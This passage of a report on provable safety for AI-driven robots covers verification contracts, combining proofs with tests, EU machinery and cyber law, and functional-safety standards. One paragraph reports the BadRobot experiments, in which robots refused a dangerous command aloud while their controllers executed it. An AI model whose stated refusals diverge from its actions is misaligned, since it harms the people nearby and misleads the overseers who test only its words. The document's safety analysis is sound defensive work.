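| Kinetic energy at 1 m/s | 12.5 J | 50 J |
| Average force on the person | 625 N | 2,500 N |
| Highest speed that keeps the average force at 50 N | 0.28 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Energy released if its centre of mass falls 0.8 m | 196 J | 785 J |

The heavy robot has four times the mass, so it has the same energy at half the speed. Soft padding that lengthens the stopping distance from 2 to 10 centimetres cuts the average force to a fifth for both robots. Gears and motors can enforce a maximum speed on a level floor, but they can't limit the energy of a fall, which comes from gravity. Even if its motors never move it faster than 0.14 metres per second, the heavy robot could fall on someone with almost 16 times the energy it would have at 1 metre per second. Only a lighter or lower body reduces that energy, so limits on motors protect people much better from a wheeled robot with a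 low centre of mass than from a humanoid.

Physical limits also don't prevent harm through objects. A robot needs only a few newtons to push a plugged-in hairdryer into the bath. A limit on reach could keep the robot away from the shelf where the hairdryer usually lies, but it wouldn't help if someone left the hairdryer on the edge of the tub. Young presents these limits as ongoing work and leaves modelling real robots' motors and control circuits to future research.

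### The British research programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has a £59 million programme based on these ideas, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and will run until the end of 2027. The original goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

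The programme has since moved away from physical machines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would probably soon exist anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but let existing projects continue to their planned end.

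Cybersecurity now comes first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams that build and verify security-critical components or try to break them. The 2026 plan lists "robotics in human environments" as one of many possible applications.

Dalrymple's reasons for the change were that cybersecurity is urgent and that information technology gives faster feedback. The change did not follow a failed attempt by ARIA to model homes, so it is not evidence that the framework can't work for household robots. But it makes a demonstration on such a robot less likely before the programme ends.

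The programme still funds research on a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Part of the programme therefore deals with how people affected by a system can agree on which risks are acceptable.

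## How do separate proofs combine into a claim about a whole robot?

A proof about a kernel or a safety filter does not by itself make a robot safe, because it relies on assumptions about the rest of the machine. Separate proofs combine into a claim about the whole robot only if another part guarantees each assumption or the claim includes it as a condition. In a household robot, some guarantees can come only from tests and measurements, so the combined claim is weaker than the individual proofs. The most complete chain of proofs on a real robot covers a small machine that drives in a straight line.

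### Contracts between parts

Engineers combine separate proofs using a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. They write a contract for each part, with an assumption about what the part receives and a guarantee about what it does. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses a simple version, in which the guarantee must always hold if the assumption always holds. Engineers can prove each contract without looking inside the other parts, then check that the contracts are compatible.

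*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, gives a small example. Part A assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice its input. Part B makes the same assumption and guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Part C assumes nothing and adds its two inputs. The whole system must keep its output below 50 for any input below 10.

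Suppose A's output goes to both B and C, and B's output also goes to C. If all values are whole numbers, the system's input is at most 9, so A's output is at most 17. This satisfies B's assumption, and B's output is at most 31. C's output is therefore at most 48, which proves the claim. But if the values can have decimals, an input of 9.9 allows outputs of 19.7 from A, 34.6 from B and 54.3 from C. C's output then exceeds the system's limit even though every part fulfils its contract.

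A robot's parts form a loop, so the assumptions in the proofs about them may be circular. A camera may locate people accurately only if the robot moves slowly, while the controller may slow the robot in time only if the camera locates people accurately. An engineer can't simply assume each guarantee to prove the other. The usual solution is to prove that both guarantees hold when the robot starts, and that if both have held so far, each will also hold at the next step.

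### A chain for one robot

Suppose a manufacturer rebuilds Pixel with the seL4 kernel, a safety filter and wheel brakes, and wants to claim that the base never touches a person while driving at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. The table shows what each part would have to contribute, with illustrative figures.

| Part | Guarantee | Assumptions | Evidence | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | No other program can alter the filter or its data | The processor works as documented and the configuration is correct | Machine-checked proof | Yes |
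| Link to the operator | The robot accepts commands and updates only from authorized senders | The keys stay secret and the underlying mathematical problem stays hard | Proof about the protocol and a reduction | Yes, if the problem is hard |
| Sensing | The map shows every person within 3 metres, at most 10 centimetres from their true position | Light and clutter resemble those in the tests | Tests on held-out data | No |
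| Policy | None | None | None needed for this claim | No |
| Filter | It orders full braking early enough to stop before contact | The kernel, sensing and brakes fulfil their guarantees, and people approach at 1.6 metres per second or less | Machine-checked proof | Yes |
| Brakes | The base slows by at least 3 metres per second squared, starting within 0.1 seconds | The floor is dry and the brakes are not worn | Workshop measurements | No |

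The policy has no proof, but it doesn't need one, because the filter's proof covers every motion the policy could propose. Sensing and brakes also lack proofs, which is a much more serious problem because the filter's proof relies on guarantees about both.

No part of the robot can guarantee that the floor is dry or that people walk slowly, so the final claim has to state these assumptions. It covers only dry floors and people who approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second, and a manufacturer that leaves these limits out of its brochure is claiming more than it has proved.

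Two contracts can also seem compatible when they aren't. The sensing guarantee might describe where a person was when the camera took the image. If the filter reads the map a tenth of a second later, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second has moved 16 centimetres, more than the 10 centimetres the filter allows for. To prevent such mismatches, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each interface specify its units, coordinate system, period of validity and uncertainty, and how a part reports an unknown result.

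A missing contract can be just as dangerous. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes the BadRobot experiments. In several cases, a robot refused a dangerous command aloud while its motion controller carried it out. These robots would have passed a safety test that checked only their spoken answers.

### Combining proofs with tests

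If a system needs every part to work, its probability of failure is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. For example, if sensing fails in at most 1% of episodes and the brakes fail in at most 0.1%, a system that depends on both fails in at most 1.1%, whether or not the failures are related.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and manufacturers' guarantees in this way. In the main example, a simulated car has to brake before it gets too close to the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance, and the software uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees it when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two readings are accurate. The median is either one of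 those two or lies between them, so it is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong.

This argument covers 35% of the situations in the example, so the researchers could run all their simulated tests on the other 65%. After eight hours of testing, they had 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole car for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence.

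The method saves testing time, since 15 minutes with the sensor guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. But a bound of 94.59% allows a violation in about one of every 18 episodes. More testing could not raise it above 99%, because the analysis assumes that full braking works as specified in only 99% of cases. In a second example, a drone flying in wind, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. Both examples were simulations, and the researchers assumed the sensor guarantees instead of obtaining them from manufacturers.

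AI has made writing these proofs much faster. The researchers wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time, whereas Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. Claude Code can't change what it has to prove, because the tool generates the theorems from the contracts.

### When the policy and the filter fail together

A safety filter is a second layer of protection, so an accident requires both the policy and the filter to fail. The accident rate is

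λ × m

where λ is how often the policy proposes a dangerous motion and m is the share of *those* motions that the filter misses. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous motion once in 100 hours. In separate tests, the filter missed one dangerous motion in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the rate is 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one accident per million hours.

Now suppose that the policy goes wrong mostly because of glare from a window, and that the filter uses the same camera. If the filter misses one in 100 of the dangerous motions that occur in glare, the accident rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would then have more than two accidents a day instead of one every six weeks. Both parts still perform as well as their own tests showed, but the filter's tests didn't concentrate on the moments when the policy fails.

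Even occasional glare can largely determine the accident rate. If 1% of the dangerous motions occur in glare and the filter misses half of those, m is about 0.0051, and the accident rate is 51 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

Showing that the failures are independent enough takes a lot of testing. To establish with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the policy's dangerous proposals, the manufacturer needs to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. If the policy makes one dangerous proposal per 100 hours, this takes about 3 million hours, as long as testing the whole robot to show that it has fewer than one accident per million hours. Multiplying the two failure rates saves time only if engineers can stage the dangerous moments realistically or have another reason to believe that the failures are unrelated.

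One such reason is that the layers use different physical principles. For example, the filter could use a laser scanner while the policy uses cameras. In the example from Vin and colleagues, the radar has trouble with narrow vehicles and the laser with rain, so one usually works when the other doesn't, but neither guarantee holds for a motorcycle in the rain.

The multiplication is meaningless if an attacker can alter the filter, because the attacker can then choose what it misses. Isolating the filter helps, but is not enough if it has a fixed miss rate. An attacker who controls only the policy can make it propose a dangerous motion every second. A filter that misses one in 10,000 would let one through about every three hours, or sooner if the attacker knows which motions it tends to miss. A deterministic proof is far more useful here because it rules out misses within its model. The attacker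 would have to break one of the proof's assumptions, for example by blinding a sensor.

### Whether provable security is provable safety

Activant Capital claims that in physical AI, provable security "is the same as provable safety". The chain for Pixel supports part of this claim. The filter's proof covers only one program, so it no longer applies to the robot if an attacker replaces that program. A safety proof about software therefore always needs a security guarantee that the proved code is the code running on the robot.

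Engineers can provide this with signed updates, software checks at start-up, and attestation, in which a computer gives others evidence of which software it is running. Collins Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019) describes a library of standard design changes that includes attestation, filters, isolation and monitors. When an engineer applies one of these changes, the tool adds the change's properties to the design as contracts and checks them.

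But a perfectly secure robot can still hurt someone while obeying its owner. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home resident who asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". The robot could scald the resident without violating any security property, since the command was genuine, the software was unaltered and no data leaked. Activant's own essay reports a less serious case, in which a fleet of empty Waymo cars converged on an Atlanta neighbourhood and blocked its roads, although nobody had hacked them.

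The military drone project HACMS shows the same difference in an actual proof. Its autopilot software ensured that incoming commands were authenticated and followed the communication protocol. This guarantee protects only against malformed messages, as *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out, so a well-formed, authenticated command to fly into a hillside would satisfy it.

A robot can also be safe in some respects without being secure. A circuit that limits a motor's current restricts an attacker and a faulty policy equally, provided that software can't change the limit. But a robot that never touches anyone can still send video of the bathroom to a stranger. Activant rightly warns that a break-in can lead to injury, but it's wrong to treat safety and security as the same property. A security proof doesn't cover what the policy will do when no attacker is involved.

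### Emergency stops and urgent patches

Safety and security requirements sometimes conflict. An emergency stop has to work for anyone, including a visitor who has never used the robot, but every other command should work only for authorized people. If the robot required a password before stopping, a child whose fingers were caught in the gripper couldn't stop it.

The designer can resolve this by letting anyone stop the robot but allowing only an authorized person to restart it. A button on the robot's body, wired directly to the safety controller, works even if an attacker has taken over the main computer, and only people in the room can misuse it. A wireless stop is harder to protect. If the robot stops whenever it loses its connection, anyone who jams the radio signal can halt it.

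This solution assumes that stopping is harmless. It usually is for a wheeled base on a level floor, but a humanoid may fall, and a robot helping someone out of a bath must not let go. On such robots, the button has to start a controlled stop, which depends on software and so brings back some of the security problem.

Software updates cause a second conflict. When attackers are already using a flaw, the robot maker should fix it within days, but an assessor may have approved only one exact version of the software. Even a patch that has nothing to do with motion can affect safety. Suppose a patch encrypts the messages between the sensors and the filter, delaying them by 50 milliseconds. If the robot and a person are moving towards each other at 1.5 and 1.6 metres per second, they get about 16 centimetres closer in that time. The filter then has to start braking when they are 1.64 metres apart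 instead of 1.49, or its proof no longer applies.

Engineers usually put the filter and the stop function on a separate safety controller, a small computer that rarely changes. The maker can then patch the Wi-Fi software or retrain the policy without touching the approved controller, as long as the new version meets the contracts between the controller and the rest of the robot, including those about timing. The inspection robot in *Safe-ROS* has such a separate safety system, but the proof does not cover how that system interacts with the rest of the robot.

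In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) consider it impractical to verify control software again after every change. They instead prove the correctness of a monitor that accepts a controller's decision if it is known to be safe and otherwise brakes. Their proof uses symbols for quantities such as delay, so an engineer whose patch adds 50 milliseconds only has to enter a new number. The proof also works for a different controller or vehicle if the mathematical model still fits. In their simulations, aggressive controllers violated the model's assumptions more often than gentle ones.

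When the proved part changes, engineers must rerun its proofs and repair any that fail. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, 2026) reports that seL4 requires maintaining roughly 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. This is a strong reason to keep the proved part small.

### The 2026 agenda for lifecycle assurance

Two research agendas from 2026 extend this approach to the whole life of a robot. One of them, *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), argues that reliability requires continuous work and can't come from a single certificate. Robots in use would report when an assumption fails, and engineers would use these reports to correct the tests, proofs and contracts. The agenda also proposes that makers publish each robot's assumptions, known limitations and fallback behaviour in a standard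 form.

In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng and colleagues warn that a failure at any boundary between parts can undo guarantees elsewhere. They also expect contracts to reduce the work after an update. If a new vision model fulfils the old model's contract, engineers need to recheck only that contract and the evidence that depends on it.

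The agenda sets out four stages. Researchers would start with small tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as verifying a simple guardrail or a translation from one programming language to another. They would then show that guarantees for a whole system still hold after a part is replaced. Third, they would build a robot with a continuously updated assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. Last, they would verify large models directly. The agenda argues that makers shouldn't have to wait for this last stage, because a verified controller can take over whenever there is no longer enough evidence to trust the model.

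This seems the most realistic route to a whole-robot claim, but it depends heavily on perception. Engineers would turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and relations, then prove things about how the robot uses the list. If the list omits a pedestrian, every later proof may be correct, but only for a scene without that pedestrian. The agenda describes this problem but doesn't solve it, and it reports no robot that has passed through the stages.

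The agenda also advises against merging proofs, tests and field reports into a single confidence score. ScenicProver produces a single probability but prints it with a tree of the supporting proofs, tests and assumptions, so a reader can see that the 99% figure for the brakes is an assumption.

### Robots with a nearly complete chain

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) come closest to a complete chain of safety proofs for a real robot. They proved that a GoPiGo3, a small two-wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second, does not drive into an obstacle ahead. They generated a monitor from a theorem about the robot's motion, then proved that the monitor remains correct when a processor with limited precision does the arithmetic and when a verified compiler translates the program into machine code. The result covers the instructions the processor executes, whereas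 most proofs about robots cover only a mathematical model.

The monitor lets the robot drive only if the obstacle is further away than the robot can travel before the next check. At top speed, the robot travels 5.5 centimetres in the 0.22 seconds between checks. The researchers tested the monitor with a deliberately faulty controller that accelerated to top speed near an obstacle. The monitor overruled the controller when the obstacle was about 4.6 centimetres away, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare.

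The remaining gaps are where one would expect from the table for Pixel. The distance sensor detects only about 94% of obstacles and covers only 25 degrees ahead. The theorem assumes that the sensor readings and the motors are reliable, and its proof does not cover the drivers that connect them to the program.

The work also assumes that the untrusted controller can't write to the monitor's memory. seL4's integrity theorem guarantees this, so the two results would fit together well. On the HACMS quadcopter, seL4 ran on the mission computer, while the flight computer ran the redesigned flight code on another verified system, eChronos, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. That project provided the security part of a chain of proofs, but no proof that the aircraft avoids people.

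Neither project had to include a large learned policy in its proofs. To include one, engineers would have to use a verified property of the neural network in a proof about the whole machine. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, Vehicle, which generates definitions for four theorem provers from a single specification of the network. For now, it helps only with networks small enough to verify.

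## Do laws, standards or buyers require proof, and should they?

No general law in the European Union, the United States or China requires a company to prove mathematically that a robot is safe or secure before selling it. European law comes closest because some of its requirements are absolute, but manufacturers can meet them with risk assessments, tests and documents. Technical standards recommend proof for some safety software but rarely require it. Whether the law should require more depends largely on how likely an attack on many robots at once seems.

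### What European machinery law asks for

The main European law for robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines conformity assessment as the process for "demonstrating whether" a machine fulfils the essential health and safety requirements, a list of mandatory design rules. The manufacturer must also carry out a risk assessment, which means identifying hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the injuries are, and then removing the hazards or reducing the risks. Neither the conformity assessment nor the risk assessment requires a proof.

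Some of the requirements would nevertheless make good specifications. For example, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer defines that space as a marked area of floor, engineers could prove that a safety filter keeps the robot inside it, under the usual assumptions about sensors and brakes, or they could just test it. A general clause softens every requirement. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet an objective, the machine must come as close as possible.

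Compliance with other requirements cannot be proved at all. For example, manufacturers have to consider the psychological stress that people may feel when they share a space with a machine, and this stress still has no precise specification.

The rules on stopping are awkward for humanoids, which fall over without power. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. The regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could perhaps kneel before its motors switch off.

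The regulation excludes machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, a category that probably covers Pixel in its present form. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under separate European rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is not obvious whether a home humanoid counts as such an appliance, and its maker has to settle that first.

A planned software update does not count as a "substantial modification", even if it retrains the robot's whole policy, because the term covers only changes that affect safety and that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Instead, the original risk assessment must cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them when the machine goes on sale.

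### Learned safety functions need an outside assessor

For most machines, the manufacturer may declare conformity without involving anyone else. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories in which a third party must assess the product. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national government. One category covers safety components, and another covers systems built into a machine, when these have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

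If a manufacturer sells a version of Pixel with a safety filter, the learned policy that fetches the snack does not by itself trigger this rule, because it performs no safety function. A neural network that locates people for the filter does perform one, so it triggers the rule. If that network is built into the robot, the notified body has to assess only that system, not the rest of the robot.

A conventional laser scanner that detects people belongs to a lower category. Its manufacturer can declare conformity without a third party if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards that the law accepts as evidence of compliance) and those standards cover all the relevant requirements. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, and robots built that way are also the easiest to prove things about.

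Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts the rules on autonomy and self-evolving behaviour among the regulation's central features, but the regulation's list of definitions does not cover "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only networks that keep learning after the sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, also includes networks whose weights no longer change, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek has a commercial interest in this broader reading because it sells assessments. But the broader reading makes more sense as safety policy, since freezing a network does not make its mistakes easier to foresee.

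An official guide may help. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that a drafting group was still working on it in April 2026, with AI as one of its topics. The guide will not be binding, so the courts may have to decide.

The same meeting discussed a problem for robots without fences. France argued that the regulation requires physical guards, while the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for machinery risk assessment, would allow alternatives where guards are impractical. The experts agreed that the draft needs to be aligned with the regulation, but some did not want guards to be the only acceptable solution.

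### Protection against corrupted software

The regulation also sets security requirements under the heading "protection against corruption". Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must record interventions in its software. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale must cover five years from each upload.

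Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties. The regulation thus covers attacks that a manufacturer could reasonably have expected. Since the publications about Unitree, these certainly include a phone connecting with a well-known shared key. A security proof instead covers every attack that its model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of.

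A new European standard, EN 50742, is meant to spell out these requirements. The European Commission had asked for standards on corruption by 20 January 2026, but IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October that the final vote on EN 50742 was still under way. Under the standard, the manufacturer lists the software, data and connections whose corruption could endanger people, then compares the abilities of likely attackers with the effort an attack would take. It uses this comparison and the severity of the possible injury to choose one of four security levels for each safety function, from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 for an almost certain attack.

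The measures include closing unused connections, checking that commands come from an authorised source, and starting only software the manufacturer has signed. Engineers could prove that a program does each of these correctly. But as IBF Solutions describes the standard, the manufacturer supports its choices with a documented threat analysis.

CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a postponement to December 2027, partly because small firms need to hire or train experts. In April, the Commission told the expert group that it foresaw no delay. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no postponement among the July 2026 changes.

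The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products with digital elements in general, from baby monitors to software. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

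Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces the central requirement, "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Products must also come to market without *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, so a manufacturer could not keep selling a robot with a published, unfixed command injection flaw. The rule does not require the manufacturer to show that the robot has no unknown flaws, which is the main thing a proof could add.

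### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but not formal proof.

Robot makers would originally have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act so that only a few of its provisions apply directly to machinery (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

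| Date | What applies to robots |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the rules on self-evolving safety functions and corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the change reorganises the duties rather than abolishing them, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. This makes the change the most obvious opportunity for anyone who wants European law to require proofs for particular components.

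### The United States and China

The American federal government does not approve robots before sale, except in special cases such as medical devices. In workplaces, employers are mainly responsible for safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and on every employer's duty to remove recognised serious hazards. The industry's robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, but inspectors can use it to show that the industry recognised a hazard.

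The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates home robots mostly after they are sold. A company that learns of a defect that could seriously injure people must report it within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Injured people can also sue. After somebody has been hurt, American courts decide whether the robot was unreasonably dangerous, whereas European law requires evidence beforehand.

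China requires certification for listed products such as household appliances, but its dedicated robot certificate, the CR mark, is voluntary. Many of its robot standards are also only recommendations, which have the prefix GB/T instead of GB. But since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The ministry set up a committee for humanoid standards in late 2025.

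### Failure classes and where standards recommend proof

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Its standards sort safety functions into classes. ISO 13849, the usual standard for machines, has performance levels from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table shows the range of dangerous failure rates for each class, for functions in frequent or continuous use.

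| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

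Engineers calculate these rates from the known failure rates of parts, the amount of duplication and the share of faults that the machine's self-checks detect, rather than by running the finished machine for millions of hours. If a scanner fails dangerously 8 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, a safety controller 10⁻⁸ times and the brakes 6 × 10⁻⁸ times, the whole stop function fails 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in 6.7 million hours, which meets level d.

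Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. IEC 61508 instead recommends techniques for avoiding mistakes, and the recommendations get stronger as the level rises. The standard makes no recommendation about formal proof at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. An engineer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the decision. The classes for machinery stop at the equivalent of SIL 3, so a robot maker who follows them never reaches the level at which formal proof is highly recommended.

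Formal methods suit this kind of software because its logic is small and fixed. A stop function might have two sensor channels, a reset button and one bit of memory that records whether the machine has stopped. Each of the four is on or off, which gives 16 combinations. A program can instantly check all 16 to confirm that the motors are off whenever either channel detects a person and stay off afterwards until somebody presses reset.

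A learned person detector fits the scheme badly. If one person approaches the robot every hour and the detector misses one in 10,000, it fails once in 10,000 hours, which is just too often for even the lowest class. To reach level d, it would have to miss fewer than one person in a million. The usual calculation would not include these misses, because it counts broken parts, not errors by a working network. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise level d for the computer that runs a detector, even though the detector misses people far more often than level d allows.

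Other industries give proof a more definite role. In aviation, a supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some tests of flight software with formal proofs. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, requires a formally verified design. Buyers rarely ask for that level, and it covers narrowly defined products such as smart card chips, not walking robots.

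### Standards written for robots

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. The old edition set level d as the general class for safety functions unless a risk assessment justified another. The new edition specifies a class for each function. It also includes the limits on contact force and pressure for robots that work beside people, and calls for manufacturers to consider cyberattacks that could affect safety. It does not cover robots in homes. An older standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

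Neither was written for machines that have to keep balancing. The ISO 25785-1 project is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". It is still under development, so a maker cannot yet certify a humanoid against it. Ding and colleagues' experiments with stopping a Unitree G1 show that the standard has many questions to settle, including what counts as a safe stop.

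IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for components, whole systems and the manufacturer's development process. Its security levels range from protection against accidental or casual misuse (level 1) to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources (level 4). EN 50742 allows IEC 62443 as an alternative to its own method. A certificate for the development process shows that a company systematically looks for flaws and handles reports about them, but not that a particular robot has no flaws. Such a process would have improved Unitree's response in 2025.

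To meet UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles, a developer must provide an assurance case. The standard does not set a pass mark for a robot's behaviour or prescribe a fixed series of tests. For example, a developer might claim that the robot stops for people in poor light, and support the claim with a proof about the filter, test results for the camera and records from robots in use. Of the standards here, UL 4600 best suits the chain of evidence for a robot like Pixel, because it allows both proofs and measurements. Its weakness is that a persuasive argument may still omit a hazard, so it relies on someone noticing the omission.

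### What robot certificates cover

Buyers usually see certificates rather than proofs, and they can learn little from a certificate's name about what was checked. In 2025, the Chinese company AgiBot announced that its A2 humanoid had certificates for China, Europe and the United States. The Chinese one was the CR mark, and the European ones concerned the old Machinery Directive and the rules for radio equipment. The American one came from the Federal Communications Commission, whose main concern is radio interference. It doesn't cover whether the robot is safe around people, though a reader of the announcement could easily assume it does.

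The CE mark on European products is the manufacturer's own claim that the product meets the applicable requirements, and for many machines no outsider has checked it. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. But the Commission told its expert group that machines with these certificates will also have to meet the new requirements on AI and protection against corruption where these apply, if necessary with a supplementary certificate covering only those points.

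Suppliers now sell safety as part of their platforms. Nvidia, whose chips run many learned policies, introduced Halos for Robotics in June 2026. Halos, which began as a safety programme for self-driving cars, combines chips, software, development tools and an inspection laboratory. Nvidia presents this as safety for the whole system, and a robot maker may well save time by starting from inspected parts. In the chain for Pixel, though, an inspected computer supports only the assumption that the processor works as documented. The robot maker still needs evidence for the sensors, the brakes, the filter and the way they work together, and the learned policy remains unverified.

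A customer can require more than the law does. A warehouse operator that buys 150 robots can require a machine-checked proof of the filter as a condition of the contract. A family that buys one robot doesn't have that bargaining power and probably doesn't know anyone who could read the proof, which is one reason to consider a legal requirement.

### Reasons to make proof compulsory

The best reason to require proof is that attackers can cause a rare failure on purpose. Hours of testing offer almost no protection against them, but a proof protects against attacks that fall within its model.

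Robots of the same model also share their flaws. The key that Unitree built into its robots worked on all of them, whereas a faulty gas boiler endangers only one house. A buyer who accepts a cheap, insecure robot therefore puts other people at risk too, because a hijacked robot can attack a neighbour's robot. Economists usually regard such side effects as a justification for regulation.

Language models now write many proofs that used to take specialists years. This considerably weakens the old answer to both points, which was that proofs cost too much. Proofs also have an advantage over tests for regulators, because an assessor can rerun the proof checker on an ordinary computer, without a robot or a laboratory, and get the same result.

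### Reasons against

Manufacturers could easily satisfy a poorly written rule without making anyone safer. If the law required "a formal proof of safety" but let the manufacturer choose the specification, a company could prove only that its robot never exceeds 100 metres per second. Even a proof offered in good faith may mislead people if it is narrow. Parents who read that a robot is "provably collision-free" might leave a toddler alone with it, even though the proof covers only the wheeled base and assumes that nobody runs. An official label would increase this false confidence.

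Requiring proofs would also cost small companies more per robot. Suppose the proofs cost $2 million. A company that sells 100,000 robots would pay $20 per robot, while a company that sells 100 would pay $20,000, more than the cost of all the parts in Pixel. If AI cut the cost by a factor of 30, which is within the range reported for one large verification project, the small company would pay about $670 per robot. Shared verified components would reduce this further. But CECIMO's complaint suggests that small firms would also struggle to find people who understand the proofs.

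The most serious objection to requiring proof is that delaying robots can also lead to injuries. For example, 1,000 warehouse robots might prevent 30 lifting injuries a year and cause 3 other injuries. A proof requirement that kept them off the market for a year would result in 27 more injuries. If the proofs then prevented 2 of the 3 injuries the robots cause each year, the requirement would take 13.5 years to make up for the delay.

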